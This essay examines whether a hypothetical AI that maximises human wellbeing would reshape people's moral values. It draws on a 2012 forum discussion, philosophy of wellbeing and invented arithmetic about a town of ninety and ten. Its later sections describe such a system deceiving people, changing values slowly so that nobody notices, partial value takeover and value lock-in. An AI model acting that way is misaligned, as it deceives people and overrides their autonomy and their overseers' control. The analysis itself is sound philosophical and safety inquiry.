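# Whether AI systems that optimise for human wellbeing can shift moral values over time

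## The question and the ideas behind it

A wellbeing optimiser is an AI system whose goal is to maximise total human wellbeing. Nobody has built one. Philosophers and AI safety researchers discuss the idea because it sounds like one of the kindest goals anyone could give a machine, but is complicated because how well people's lives go depends partly on what they value. Someone who thinks divorce is shameful suffers more from a divorce than someone who does not. A system designed to help could try to save the marriage or change the person's mind about divorce. The open questions are whether such a system would change people's moral values, in which direction, and whether the change would be reform or imposition, meaning a change that people did not choose and would have rejected beforehand.

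The goal of optimising for wellbeing comes from utilitarianism, the moral theory that our only duty is to maximise total wellbeing. It also fits how engineers build many learning systems. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score, and total wellbeing has the form of a score, even if nobody knows how to compute it.

In 2012 a contributor to an online discussion of AI safety posed a usefully narrow version of the question. The contributor imagined an AI that maximises subjective human wellbeing, which is richer than physical pleasure and depends on the mental facts about each person. The AI models this wellbeing at least as well as the most perceptive human can work out what another person values. It cannot rewire brains, so it can change people's values no more than humans can already change one another's. The contributor asked whether such an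 AI would be safe to build and whether the result would be good.

### What the assumptions rule out, and what they leave

Arguments about machines that maximise happiness tend to end early, when someone points out that a sufficiently advanced system could operate on people's brains until they were content with anything. The ban on rewiring rules out that scenario. The remaining question is whether the system would start doing harm as soon as it was placed in today's society, or only after it had invented new technology.

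The modelling assumption, that the system understands people as well as the best human does, rules out disasters caused by plain misunderstanding. A crude optimiser might force everyone into a pleasant virtual world, but most people would hate that, and a system that understood them would count their horror as a loss. Other errors remain possible. Even perceptive people misjudge their own spouses, and matching the best human is a lower standard than it sounds for a system with influence over everybody.

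The ban on rewiring is also less precise than it looks. A broad reading would forbid the system to do anything, because every conversation changes the brain a little, and a narrow reading would invite loopholes. "What humans can do to one another" covers a wide range too. It could mean the influence of an ordinary neighbour or of the most manipulative person who ever lived. It could also mean one adviser talking to one person, or to hundreds of millions of people at once and remembering all of it. Each of those conversations would be of a human kind, but no human has ever done this. The most useful reading limits the kind of influence and leaves the amount open, because a system with no more influence than a neighbour would be harmless but would tell us very little about AI.

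On that reading the system still has a good deal to work with:

- Argument and advice, including the choice of which facts to mention and when.
- Deception, flattery and emotional pressure. These are forms of manipulation, influence that works by getting round a person's judgement instead of giving it reasons. Humans do this to each other constantly, so the ban on rewiring does not exclude it.
- Incentives such as money, jobs, praise and the approval of one's neighbours.
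- Upbringing. Most children take on much of the outlook of the adults who raise them, and a system with a hand in schooling would reach people before they had settled values with which to resist.
- The wider environment: what people read, whom they meet, how rich and how healthy they are. A programme of redistribution or better medical care might well shift people's values without anybody having aimed at that.

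Only argument and advice look much like persuasion in the everyday sense. The ban will probably reassure someone who thinks of the system as a very good debater more than someone who thinks of it as a school system, an employer and a newspaper combined.

### Three accounts of wellbeing

Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean how well a life goes for the person living it. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) explains that this excludes things that are good only as a means, such as wealth. Wellbeing is also distinct from moral goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of donating to charity, which may be morally good and good for the recipients, while it remains an open question whether it is good for the giver.

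Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, measured pleasures by their intensity and duration; John Stuart Mill added that some kinds, such as the pleasure of reading Shakespeare, are better in quality than others. Desire theorists hold that people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want. Economists adopted this view because choices reveal preferences, whereas pleasure is private and hard to measure. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people in their own right, not merely because people enjoy or want them.

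A man enjoys the company of friends who secretly find him tedious, and he will never find out. A hedonist would say that he is missing nothing. A desire theorist would say that he is worse off than he believes if he wants friends who like him, but fine if he only wants company. An objective-list theorist who includes friendship on the list would say that he lacks it whatever he wants.

A wellbeing optimiser advising the man should probably keep the secret if its designers were hedonists. If they were desire theorists, it could find him friends who like him, or it could persuade him that sincerity in friends does not matter much, and persuasion may well be easier. On an objective list theory, persuading him would achieve nothing, because he would still have no friends. The choice of theory therefore determines whether changing a person's values counts as a way of helping.

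Robert Nozick's 1974 experience machine is the extreme version of the case. The machine would give users whatever experiences they most valued, such as writing a great novel, without their knowing that the experiences were unreal. Nozick thought plugging in would be a serious mistake, and many people agree and conclude that hedonism is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions against dismissing hedonism so quickly. Hedonists can reply that people get more pleasure from life when they believe real achievement matters for its own sake, so a hedonist should expect the intuition against the machine to be widespread even if hedonism is true.

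Desire theories need a closer look because the 2012 thought experiment makes wellbeing depend on mental facts about each person, and desires are among the plainest of these. Other people can also alter desires. On the simplest desire theory, each satisfied desire adds to a person's wellbeing. The philosopher Derek Parfit challenges this theory with the case of a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving for itself every morning. The drug is free and always available, and going without it hurts. Someone who starts taking it gains a strong desire and satisfies it every day, so the simplest theory implies that their life improves, which hardly anyone would accept.

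One repair gives priority to desires about one's life as a whole, since most people would prefer not to be addicts. But an orphan who grew up in a monastery might choose to stay on as a monk rather than leave to work as a cook or a gardener, because he has no conception of life outside. He has what he wants for his life as a whole, yet he might have been better off leaving. His case is close to what philosophers call an adaptive preference, one that a person forms because better options were closed to them.

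A further revision therefore counts only the desires people would have if fully informed. The standard problem case is John Rawls's grass-counter, a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this is the best life for her, while others conclude that wanting something is not what makes it good.

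All of these puzzles arise because the value of satisfying a desire seems to depend on where the desire came from. This is mostly a side issue for a human adviser, but it is close to the whole problem for a system that can shape desires on a large scale. If a designer built such a system to maximise the simple sum of satisfied desires, it would have a reason to spread harmless cravings.

None of these theories alone permits anyone to interfere in other people's lives. The pressure to intervene comes from the instruction to maximise wellbeing. A person can believe that knowledge is good for everyone and that nobody may force it on others, and an objective list of goods can include autonomy, which means living by one's own judgement.

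### Moral values and the things that resemble them

Moral values are a person's standing views on what is right, wrong or worth caring about. They are easy to confuse with other things that change alongside them. Suppose a woman stops eating meat. If she has come to think it wrong to kill animals for food, her moral values have changed. But she may have gone off the flavour, which is a change of taste, or read that meat is bad for her heart, which is a change in her factual beliefs. Or she may have complied because her new employer's canteen serves no meat and her colleagues make remarks, in which case she may not have changed her mind about anything.

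Her shopping looks the same in all four cases, but what she expects of others and how long the change lasts can differ. If she thinks killing animals is wrong, she will probably think her neighbour should stop too. If she was worried about her heart, she may go back to meat when the medical advice changes. If she was only complying, she will go back when she changes jobs.

The hardest distinction to draw is between changing people's factual beliefs and changing their values. Someone who believes that needless suffering is wrong may turn against angling after learning that fish feel pain, without any change in her underlying values. A system that only corrected mistaken beliefs could change many moral judgments in this way. It is hard to object to that in itself, and much easier to object to a system that changed the underlying values. In practice a system will often do both, because choosing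 which facts to mention also influences which values people apply.

To count as a change in values, a shift also has to last. What a person says a few minutes after a conversation may reflect politeness or a passing mood. Better evidence comes from asking again weeks later, in private, when the person has nothing to gain from either answer, or from watching what they do when they think nobody is checking.

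Would a wellbeing optimiser care about the difference between compliance and conviction? There is some reason to think that it would. If a fine stops people dumping rubbish in the river, those who would still like to dump it resent the fine, and somebody has to patrol the bank. People who have come to think dumping wrong need no patrol and may resent nothing. Measured in wellbeing, conviction can be cheaper than enforcement, so a system that began by regulating conduct could find that it scored higher by working on values. Aristotle's ethics would supply a more direct reason. He held that virtue is itself part of living well, and if he was right then making people morally better raises their wellbeing even when nobody else benefits. (It would still leave the designers to say what virtue is.)

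### People already ask chatbots what to do

Parts of this are already happening. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI figure of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in early 2026. It is less clear how many of them ask about right and wrong, but two other sources give a rough idea.

In May, YouGov surveyed American adult internet users for Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) and found that 27% use AI for social or emotional purposes. Of that group, 53% (about one in seven adults online) agreed that they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, and 26% (about 7% of adults online) had used it to explore their spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs.

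The other source is *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Researchers drew a million conversations from March and April and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives. The researchers sorted these requests into nine topics, including ethics. Health, careers, relationships and money made up 76%, so ethics made up at most about a quarter of the requests, or 1.4% of all 639,000 conversations. Ethical questions could still have been more common than that, because the researchers left out general questions of opinion and counted each conversation only under its most prominent topic. For example, a woman asking whether she owes her estranged father a visit would probably have been counted under relationships.

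The volume of conversations does not measure their influence, and Anthropic concedes that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind. Zheng and colleagues offer a reason not to assume too much. They surveyed 695 Americans in two studies during 2025 and found that people who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33. A general habit of seeking moral advice from many sources accounted for most of that association. People who consult a chatbot about right and wrong thus tend to consult others as well, which makes the chatbot one source among several. A survey taken at a single point in time cannot show whether that will remain true.

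Today's chatbots already have the kind of access that the thought experiment supposes, because very large numbers of people ask them in private what they ought to do. They are not wellbeing optimisers, though, even where a laboratory's rules tell them to look after their users' wellbeing. People disagree about what a real optimiser would do with that access. Optimists expect it to make people more tolerant, because people who condemn each other's ways of living make each other miserable. Pessimists expect it to give people whatever values are easiest to satisfy. Others think the system should leave changes of value to people's own reflection rather than choose a direction for them.

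## The case that it would make people more tolerant

The 2012 thought experiment comes from *Is friendly AI trivial if the AI cannot rewire human values*, a post by a contributor called Alerus. ("Friendly AI" was then a common name for an AI that is safe and good for humanity.) In the discussion, Alerus mostly answered people who expected such a system to do terrible things, but made a more hopeful prediction in one reply.

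Alerus made this case in an exchange about outrage, after arguing that an AI that maximises wellbeing would avoid causing extreme outrage because outraged people are unhappy. Another participant found this alarming, since many sects already objected to the participant's existence and the system might defer to their outrage. Alerus conceded that the system might have a case for stopping someone whose actions caused extreme enough outrage, but argued that hostility from sects is limited, that other people's feelings counterbalance it, and that humanity would lose by acting on it. Alerus concluded that the system would do better to work towards tolerance than to stop the participant from living as before.

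Set out in full, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Intolerance harms its targets. They lose jobs, friends and sometimes their safety, or they hide how they live.
2. It often harms the people who hold it. They spend time angry about things that need not affect them, and some of them lose a son or a sister over it.
3. The system counts everyone's wellbeing, so it cannot write off the targets because they are unpopular.
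4. It therefore has a reason to reduce intolerance wherever doing so costs less than the intolerance does.
5. That reason persists year after year. Small shifts in what people read, whom they meet and what children learn at school add up, and a generation later people hold different moral values.

Hardly anyone would dispute step 1. Step 2 is an empirical claim that surveys can test, and the argument could still work without it if the harm to the targets were large enough. The weak point is the move from step 4 to step 5, because changing minds is only one way to reduce the harm. If a town is quarrelling over the call to prayer from a new mosque, the system might, without changing anyone's mind, pay for thicker windows, help the two sides live further apart, or make sure the police answer calls from the mosque promptly.

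The argument needs a reason why the system would choose persuasion over windows and policing. The best reason is probably cost, as with the fine for dumping rubbish. Someone who has stopped minding the call to prayer may never start again, and is unlikely to teach their children to mind it. Persuasion therefore looks better the further ahead the system plans, while a system that optimised only for this year's wellbeing would buy the windows.

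*The technology of liberalism* reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. It presents liberal aims as a consequence of utilitarian ones. It argues that anyone who wants to maximise utility should let people choose for themselves, because people can act on local information. It draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that central planners lack the knowledge scattered among individuals. As examples of the gains, it cites women's freedom to pursue any job and gay people's freedom from persecution.

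This is a good argument for leaving people alone, but it gives less support to the prediction that the system would change their values. A woman can become an engineer in a town that disapproves of women engineers, as long as the town lets her. Hayek's point also loses some force here, because the thought experiment assumes that the system understands each person very well, so it might know much of what a planner would not.

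### Gender roles and outrage

One participant worried that an AI could leave everyone stuck with gender roles like those of the 1950s, which would be very bad even though a complex society would still function. Alerus thought a wellbeing optimiser would have no reason to do this. Alerus said the roles declined because women disliked them and because society lost what women could have contributed outside them, and the optimiser would count both against the roles.

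This history is too simple, since contraception, household appliances and a political movement also played a part, but the argument depends only on the two harms having been real. It is less clear that they apply to other groups. Women are half the population, so their dislike of an arrangement weighs heavily in any total, whereas the dislike of a group that makes up 1% of the population does not. The loss to society also depends on the economy relying on the excluded group's work. If machines did most of the work, a country would lose much less by keeping some of its people at home.

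Alerus's general view of moral progress has the same weakness. Alerus held that the morals of successful societies win out over others, and that this often makes societies more tolerant and less violent because oppression damages them from within. If that is why tolerance spreads, we should expect it to last only as long as it helps societies succeed.

Alerus's other defence is that the system must count the distress its own methods cause. If it considered creating new people who were easier to satisfy, Alerus argued, existing people would hate the idea, so their wellbeing would fall, and they might shut the system down. Other participants cited Nazi Germany as proof that humans can transform one another's values without brain surgery. Alerus replied that a wellbeing optimiser, unlike the Nazis, would have to care about the outrage and death it caused.

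A system that counts everyone's misery has a strong reason not to send anyone to a re-education camp, for example, but participants in the discussion found two gaps in this protection. One pointed out that most of the world would probably not have intervened if Germany had persecuted its own minorities without going to war. People are outraged by what they already condemn, so counting outrage does little to protect a minority that nearly everyone despises. Another suggested that conquered people often grow satisfied with their conquerors, and gave the example of Japan and the United States after 1945. Alerus replied that this was hardly what people mean by one nation conquering another. Even so, if outrage fades within a few years, a system that adds up wellbeing over many decades might still choose actions that provoke it.

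This defence is also in tension with the prediction of tolerance. People who disapprove of their neighbours would be furious to learn that a machine was trying to change their opinions, and the system would have to count their fury too. Outrage therefore protects intolerant values as well as tolerant ones. It would push the system towards slow methods that few people notice, whichever way it was shifting values.

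### When other people's disapproval counts

An older problem in utilitarian theory underlies all this. Some of people's preferences concern their own lives, such as wanting a shorter commute. Others are external preferences, which concern how other people live or are treated, such as wanting the couple next door to marry or move out. If a utilitarian sum includes both kinds, a large majority's mild dislike of a small group can outweigh everything the group has at stake.

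Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, gave the distinction its standard form in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He thought utilitarianism appealed to people largely because it promised that each person counts for one and nobody for more than one, and that counting external preferences breaks that promise. In one of his examples, a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some citizens who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their preferences, each swimmer gets the weight of his own preference plus that of his admirers, which Dworkin called a form of double counting. Conversely, if a majority thinks a group deserves less and the total includes that opinion, each member of the group counts for less than one.

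Dworkin's answer was to leave external preferences out. He did not think a legislature could do this by inspecting votes, because votes do not show the voters' reasons and because personal and external preferences are often hard to separate. For example, a white law student in a segregated state may want white classmates. This is a preference about the people around him, but he has it only because he looks down on black people. Dworkin therefore relied on individual rights, which prevent the majority from making certain decisions when external preferences are likely to determine them.

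A wellbeing optimiser might be able to sort preferences person by person, which Dworkin's legislature could not. Some cases would be easy. People who object to sex in a public park mostly do not want to see it, which is a preference about their own experience, whereas people who object to what their neighbours do behind closed curtains are objecting to how someone else lives. The law student would still be hard to classify, however accurately the system modelled him.

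John Harsanyi, a Hungarian-American economist, initially proposed a narrower exclusion. In a 1977 essay, he argued that utilitarians should ignore people's antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, but still count their other preferences. He reasoned that utilitarians want to help people out of goodwill, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt another.

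The designer's choice between these exclusions matters a great deal because much disapproval contains no malice. A mother who believes that her neighbours' way of life will send them to hell may be praying for them. Harsanyi's list does not obviously cover her, so her distress would be counted, while Dworkin's rule would exclude it. Harsanyi later moved to Dworkin's position and excluded external preferences in general. This broader rule also removes kind external preferences, such as a stranger's wish that a famine would end. Dworkin could reply that the hungry already count in full and should not count for more because strangers wish them well.

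Harsanyi also wanted to correct preferences for factual error, much as the informed version of the desire theory does. This would remove some disapproval. If a man objects to an immigrant family moving in because he falsely believes that immigrants spread disease, Harsanyi's utilitarian can set his objection aside without deciding whether it is malicious. The system would have to settle a question of theology before it could set aside the objection of the mother who fears for her neighbours' souls in the same way.

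Leaving preferences out is more awkward for a system that measures wellbeing by how people feel. Dworkin and Harsanyi were writing about preferences, and it is fairly natural to say that some preferences should not count. But a man who lies awake upset about what his neighbours do is suffering, and to exclude his distress, the designers would have to tell the system to ignore some suffering because of its cause. Some people will accept that, and others will think that a system that ignores suffering no longer maximises wellbeing.

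Alerus's proposal avoids the awkwardness. The system counts the man's distress in full and then tries to remove it by changing his mind. This looks more neutral than Dworkin's approach, because nobody has to list preferences to ignore. But the man would lose his opinion of his neighbours as well as the argument about them, and under Dworkin's rule he loses only the argument. Many religious people would surely rather be outvoted than have their beliefs changed.

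### Ninety people and ten

An invented example makes the difference easier to see. A town has a hundred people, and ninety of them disapprove of how the other ten live. The units of wellbeing are arbitrary:

- When the ten live openly, each of the ninety loses 1 unit from disapproval, a cost of 90 in all.
- Each of the ten gains 5 from living as they wish, a gain of 50.
- Each of the ten also loses 4 to the hostility of the others, a cost of 40.

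Open practice with hostility therefore totals 50 − 90 − 40 = −80. If the town suppresses the practice, there are no gains or losses, so the total is 0. A system that could choose only between these two would suppress the practice, even though each of the ten has five times as much at stake as each neighbour.

Now suppose that the system can persuade the ninety to stop disapproving. For each person it persuades, we subtract *k* units to account for the effort and any distress or resentment. The disapproval and the hostility both disappear, so the total is 50 − 90*k*. This is higher than the total under suppression when 90*k* is less than 50, or *k* is below about 0.56.

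The town has one more option, tolerance in the strict sense. The ninety still disapprove but stop being hostile, perhaps because the town passes a law against harassment. The table compares the four options, first with all wellbeing counted and then with the ninety's disapproval left out, as Dworkin would want. The table doesn't include the cost of enforcing any law.

| What happens | Everything counted | Disapproval left out |
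|---|---|---|
| The ten live openly and face hostility | −80 | 10 |
| The town suppresses the practice | 0 | 0 |
| The ninety disapprove but leave the ten alone | −40 | 50 |
| The ninety stop disapproving | 50 − 90*k* | 50 − 90*k* |

When the system counts everything, including disapproval as lost wellbeing, strict tolerance does worse than suppression. The ten are free and safe, but ninety people are still unhappy about it, and their unhappiness outweighs the gains. Only full acceptance, or at least indifference, can do better than suppression. The argument therefore predicts more than tolerance, because such a system would favour a town whose residents did not disapprove of one another over one whose residents merely put up with one another.

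The result reverses if disapproval is not counted. Strict tolerance then scores 50, and persuasion can match that only if *k* is zero, so the system has no reason to change anyone's opinions once the hostility has stopped. If it could not stop the hostility, it would still have a reason to persuade people when *k* was below about 0.44, because the ten would be suffering 40 units of harm that even Dworkin would count.

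The figure of 0.56 depends heavily on the assumptions. The example favours suppression by treating the ten as no worse off than if they had never wanted to live differently. If hiding makes each of them 2 units worse off, suppression totals −20 and persuasion is worthwhile up to a loss of about 0.78 units per person. The time period matters even more. If the other gains and losses recur every year but persuasion is needed only once, the limit over ten years rises to about 5.6 units per person, more than five times what a person loses by feeling disapproval for a year. This arithmetic, which underlies step 5 of the argument, favours persuasion over the long run, and it would also justify putting people through a good deal of discomfort to change their minds.

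The case is weaker when the minority is smaller. If 990 people disapprove of the same ten, the limit for a single year falls from 0.56 to about 0.05. Under such a system, persuasion would be hardest to justify, and suppression easiest, for the smallest groups, which most need protection from a majority.

A designer might respond by forbidding suppression, much as a constitution does. This would protect the ten but increase the pressure on the ninety. With suppression ruled out, the best alternative to persuasion on the full count is strict tolerance, at −40, and persuasion scores higher than that whenever *k* is below 1.

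In the example, the ten merely live in a way that others dislike, but every number in the first column would be the same if they were holding dogfights. The system counts only human wellbeing, so the dogs' suffering is left out of the total, and the easiest way to raise that total might be to persuade the ninety that dogfighting is harmless fun. Most people who find the argument for tolerance attractive would want the ten to change instead. The argument assumes that the people who disapprove should change their values, but this isn't part of the instruction to maximise wellbeing, and the system could make the same calculation for persuading the ten.

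## The case that it would impose values of its own

In May 2007 a member of an online forum for utilitarians, writing as DanielLC, asked about preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible. If the aim is to make the world match what people want, wouldn't it be much easier to change what they want? Suppose a woman longs for a house by the sea. A helper could build her one or, for much less money, talk her into liking the flat she already has.

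Wei Dai, in *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, asked what would happen if programmers gave a superintelligent AI the goal of maximising the total satisfaction of everyone who ever lives, each judged by their own preferences. The AI could do this by replacing the present population with people who are easier to satisfy, or by persuading people to be happier with the world as it is. A ban on rewiring brains would still allow the persuasion. Pessimists about wellbeing optimisers start from this problem. Their argument assumes only that some values are easier to satisfy than others, and doesn't require the system to have opinions about how people should live.

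As a fix, Wei Dai considered counting only the preferences that people hold when the system makes its decision. Talking the woman out of her house by the sea would then achieve nothing, because the system would judge her future by what she wants now. But people are born and die, so the preferences that count keep changing. A system that could edit its own program would better serve its present goal by fixing the current list for good, because later versions of it would otherwise serve other people's preferences. This would be value lock-in, in which present values are fixed so firmly that they become very hard to correct later. Wei Dai doubted that utilitarians would want the people alive on one arbitrary day to shape the whole future. The post also mentions a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson to count everyone's preferences, including those of people who might have existed but never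 will. One reader replied that if every possible set of preferences had equal weight, each would cancel out its opposite.

Changing what someone wants can be benign. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, the philosopher Alexandra Zinke describes a teenager who longs to be a pop star but sings terribly. Lessons won't help, so a loving parent might interest her in painting or punk music instead. Years later, she wants to spend her honeymoon in the mountains, her husband wants the sea, and they can afford only one trip. Someone who wants both of them to be satisfied has to change what at least one of them wants.

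Zinke then takes the idea to its limit with a "preference adjustment machine", which deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and makes them want, as strongly as possible, whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the person is delighted that it is. Preference utilitarianism implies that everyone should plug in. Zinke expects most people to reject this, and considers a rule that the system should satisfy people's actual preferences where possible and change them only where it is not. She finds nothing in preference utilitarianism to justify the rule, because only the amount of satisfaction matters under that theory. The reasons for the rule seem to come from other ideas, such as autonomy. The rule would also be of little use in a town where people's preferences conflict, because it would allow the system to change somebody's preferences without specifying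 whose.

### What people already do to one another

Alerus doubted that an AI limited to human methods could do much of this. Such an AI could argue and perhaps deceive, but nobody had shown that a sufficiently clever arguer could convince anyone of anything. The critics answered with historical examples. Besides Nazi Germany, one cited the Jains, whose religion forbids harming even insects. Another thought that religious leaders had almost unlimited power over people's values, so an AI would only need to found a religion or take over an existing one. A third cited the diamond company De Beers, which had convinced people that they wanted diamonds.

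These examples show less than the critics claimed. De Beers mostly changed a taste, although many men came to feel they owed their fiancées a diamond. We hear mostly about the religions that succeeded and little about founders nobody followed. Even successful religions have trouble overcoming strong desires. The Shakers, an American Christian sect, required celibacy and kept up their numbers by taking in converts and orphans. Many of the orphans left when they grew up, and the sect has almost died out.

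In a more worrying reply, one critic argued that genes and surroundings make people what they are, so a system that completely controlled a child's surroundings from birth could produce almost any kind of human mind. The critic was imagining control through virtual reality and microscopic sensors, which goes well beyond what humans can do to one another today. But a system could also influence children through ordinary human methods, such as schools, bedtime stories and a patient companion who answers every question.

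It seems the system could not make any given adult believe just anything, but could change a population's values considerably within a generation. That may be enough, since it can choose which values to work on and avoid those that are hard to change.

### Converting the ten

In the invented town, the ten gain 5 units each from living as they wish, or 50 altogether. Persuading the ninety to stop disapproving of them subtracts *k* units per person persuaded, for effort and distress, so persuasion gives a total of 50 − 90*k*.

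The system could instead persuade the ten to want the conventional life. Suppose they come to enjoy it exactly as much as their old one. They still gain 50 between them, and the disapproval and hostility disappear because nobody is left to disapprove of. If persuading each of the ten subtracts *k′*, the total is 50 − 10*k′*.

If changing each person's mind takes 0.2 units off the total, converting the ten scores 48 and persuading the ninety scores 32, so the optimiser converts the minority. The table gives one year's totals under three assumptions about the size of this deduction. Suppressing the practice always scores 0.

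| Cost for each of the ninety | Cost for each of the ten | Persuade the ninety | Convert the ten | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 32 | 48 | Convert the ten |
| 0.2 | 10 | 32 | −50 | Persuade the ninety |
| 1.2 | 10 | −58 | −50 | Suppress the practice |

In the second row, the ten have a trait that resists change, so the majority becomes more accepting. Sexual orientation is probably such a trait, given the poor record of attempts to change it, but religion and politics are less well protected, because people change them fairly often. Converting the ten beats persuading the majority whenever *k′* is less than nine times *k*, because the majority has nine times as many people. If the ten faced 990 disapproving neighbours, their trait would have to be more than 99 times as hard to change as the neighbours' attitudes before persuading the neighbours became the better option.

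The third row adds a devout majority. Suppression scores highest in the first year. Over ten years, with persuasion needed only once, persuading the ninety scores 392 and converting the ten scores 400. A trait that is very hard to change therefore protects a minority only if the majority is easy enough to persuade.

All of this assumes that the ten enjoy their new life as much as the old one, which may well be false. With the figures in the first row, conversion still comes out ahead over a single year if they get more than 3.4 of their original 5 units. Over ten years they would need more than 4.84, because they lose a little every year if the new life is slightly worse. This is some comfort, because if people's ways of life suit them much better than the conventional one would, an optimiser that counts wellbeing over many years has a good reason to leave those ways of life alone.

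Where the lives are about equally good, though, the easiest change best serves the goal. Which change is easiest depends on how many people are on each side and how firmly they hold their views. With the same instructions, the same system could spread acceptance in one town and conformity in the next. AI researchers have since derived the incentive to change preferences in formal models, but multiplication and subtraction are enough to show it in the town example.

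The designers could fix this by leaving disapproval out of the total, as Dworkin would, but only if the town can stop the hostility. Strict tolerance then scores 50 and conversion scores 48. If the town can't stop the hostility, living openly scores 10 and conversion still scores 48, so the system would persuade the ten to stop being the kind of people their neighbours attack.

Wei Dai's repair has a different problem in this town. If the system counts only present preferences, converting the ten gets a score of −2, because they don't now want the conventional life. Persuading the ninety gets −58, because the system still counts their original disapproval. Strict tolerance gets −40, and suppression is the best option at 0. The repair therefore protects the ten's preferences but not their way of life. They are safe only if the designers combine this rule with one that excludes preferences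 about other people's lives.

### Would outrage stop it?

In the calculation above, *k* and *k′* already include the distress that Alerus expected would deter the system. The system can avoid causing that distress by leaving people's values alone or by changing them in ways that outrage nobody.

Slow change is the obvious way for an optimiser to impose its own values, because people are less likely to notice it. If a school replaced its entire reading list in September with books about the dignity of conventional life, parents would complain by October. If it replaced two books a year, they might never notice a pattern, and each book might be good. A summary of the forum post *partial value takeover without world takeover* describes how an AI could promote its values openly through writing, videos and social media, long before it could seize power. That AI has unusual values and is not trying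 to maximise anyone's wellbeing, but a wellbeing optimiser could use the same methods. The summary adds that it is unclear whether such influence would be bad if it were gradual and everyone gained from it.

Secret manipulation counts differently under different theories of wellbeing. People don't feel outrage about things they never find out, so a hedonist's optimiser could ignore a manipulation that it was sure of hiding. On a desire theory, a person who wants nobody to manipulate her is worse off when somebody does, even if she never learns of it, so a desire-based optimiser would still count the loss.

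Suppose that the would-be pop star also wants nobody to interfere with her ambition. This is a preference about her preferences, and changing her ambition would frustrate it. Zinke replies that the helper should change this second preference first. Once the girl no longer minds interference, changing her ambition frustrates nothing. If further preferences protect that one, the helper starts with the highest-level preference and works down. Zinke allows one possible exception, a preference that nobody interfere with any of her preferences, including this one. Changing it would always violate it, but satisfying enough of her other preferences could still outweigh the violation.

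This seems right as a point about the theory, but changing someone's values this way is harder by ordinary means. Someone with a machine for editing minds can start with a person's views about who should influence them. Someone who can only talk has to begin with a person who still objects, and who may become suspicious and walk away. The ban on rewiring gives adults some real protection. Children have much less, because many of them have not yet formed any view about who should influence them. Adults can also lose the protection gradually. A man who has taken a system's advice about his mortgage and his bad back for fifteen years, and has benefited from it, probably won't object when it offers opinions about his neighbours.

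Outrage would probably deter changes that are sudden and easy to see. But people must know what is happening to them to be outraged by it, and an instruction to minimise distress gives the system no reason to tell them.

### What each theory of wellbeing permits

If wellbeing is pleasure, the system can aim directly at contentment. In most cases that is also what people want. *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, estimates that the two coincide about 90% of the time for its author's own selfish preferences. The exceptions include a grumpy person who would rather stay grumpy and a monk who fasts for two weeks for a higher calling. A system that optimises for pleasure would have some reason to cheer up the grumpy person and feed the monk.

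Moral values are often among the exceptions, because having a conscience can hurt. A woman may lie awake thinking about a famine on another continent. If her distress leads her to give money, the optimiser would preserve that distress, since the people she feeds gain far more than she loses. If she only loses sleep, the easiest way to improve wellbeing is for her to care less. Concern for animals would fare even worse because, as with the dogfights, the system leaves the animals' suffering out of its total. It could therefore raise that total by persuading a man who is horrified by factory farming that chickens don't matter.

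Adaptive preferences, like the orphan's wish to stay in his monastery, expose a different weakness in desire theories. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, took the fable of the fox and the grapes as his model in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The fox can't reach the grapes, so he decides that they are sour and he doesn't want them. Elster distinguished this process, which happens without a person's awareness, from deliberate efforts to want what one can have.

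The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have been deprived for long enough learn to expect little and stop complaining, which can make their own reports a poor measure of their welfare. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine, in which nearly half of widowers but only 2.5% of widows described their health as poor or indifferent, although the widows were not healthier. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote about women in a dry region of southern India who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They did not seem angry about this until a government programme encouraged them to see it as a wrong.

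Sen's widows would be easy for a desire-based optimiser to satisfy because they expected so little. It could pay for doctors, or it could change nothing and still record few frustrated desires. It might even teach the widowers to expect as little as the widows. Sen and Nussbaum worried that governments would mistake adaptation for contentment, but an optimiser could also improve its results by causing people to adapt.

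Still, adapting to circumstances can be wise. If a runner loses a leg and comes to love chess, nobody should want her to spend her life longing to run marathons instead. One of Wei Dai's readers noted the long tradition of advice about learning to enjoy life as one finds it, and thought that an AI that persuaded people to follow it would be no disaster. But a doctor could treat the widows, whereas nobody can give the runner back her leg. An optimiser that compares only totals acts on that difference when treatment is cheap.

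Counting only informed desires would help the widows if they didn't know their illnesses were treatable, but it would not protect against someone who can change informed desires too. Zinke thinks that helping people may sometimes require changing their informed desires.

Richard Arneson, an American philosopher, illustrated the problem in 2006 with a thought experiment in which he is married to Sam, attached to his friends and family, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. He is offered a pill that would instantly remove those desires and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. These are easier to get, so he would have more satisfied desires over his lifetime, and the simple theory implies that he should take the pill. John Rawls had objected to this kind of result in 1982, arguing that people who cared only about overall satisfaction would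 have to be ready to drop any loyalty or conviction that stood in its way.

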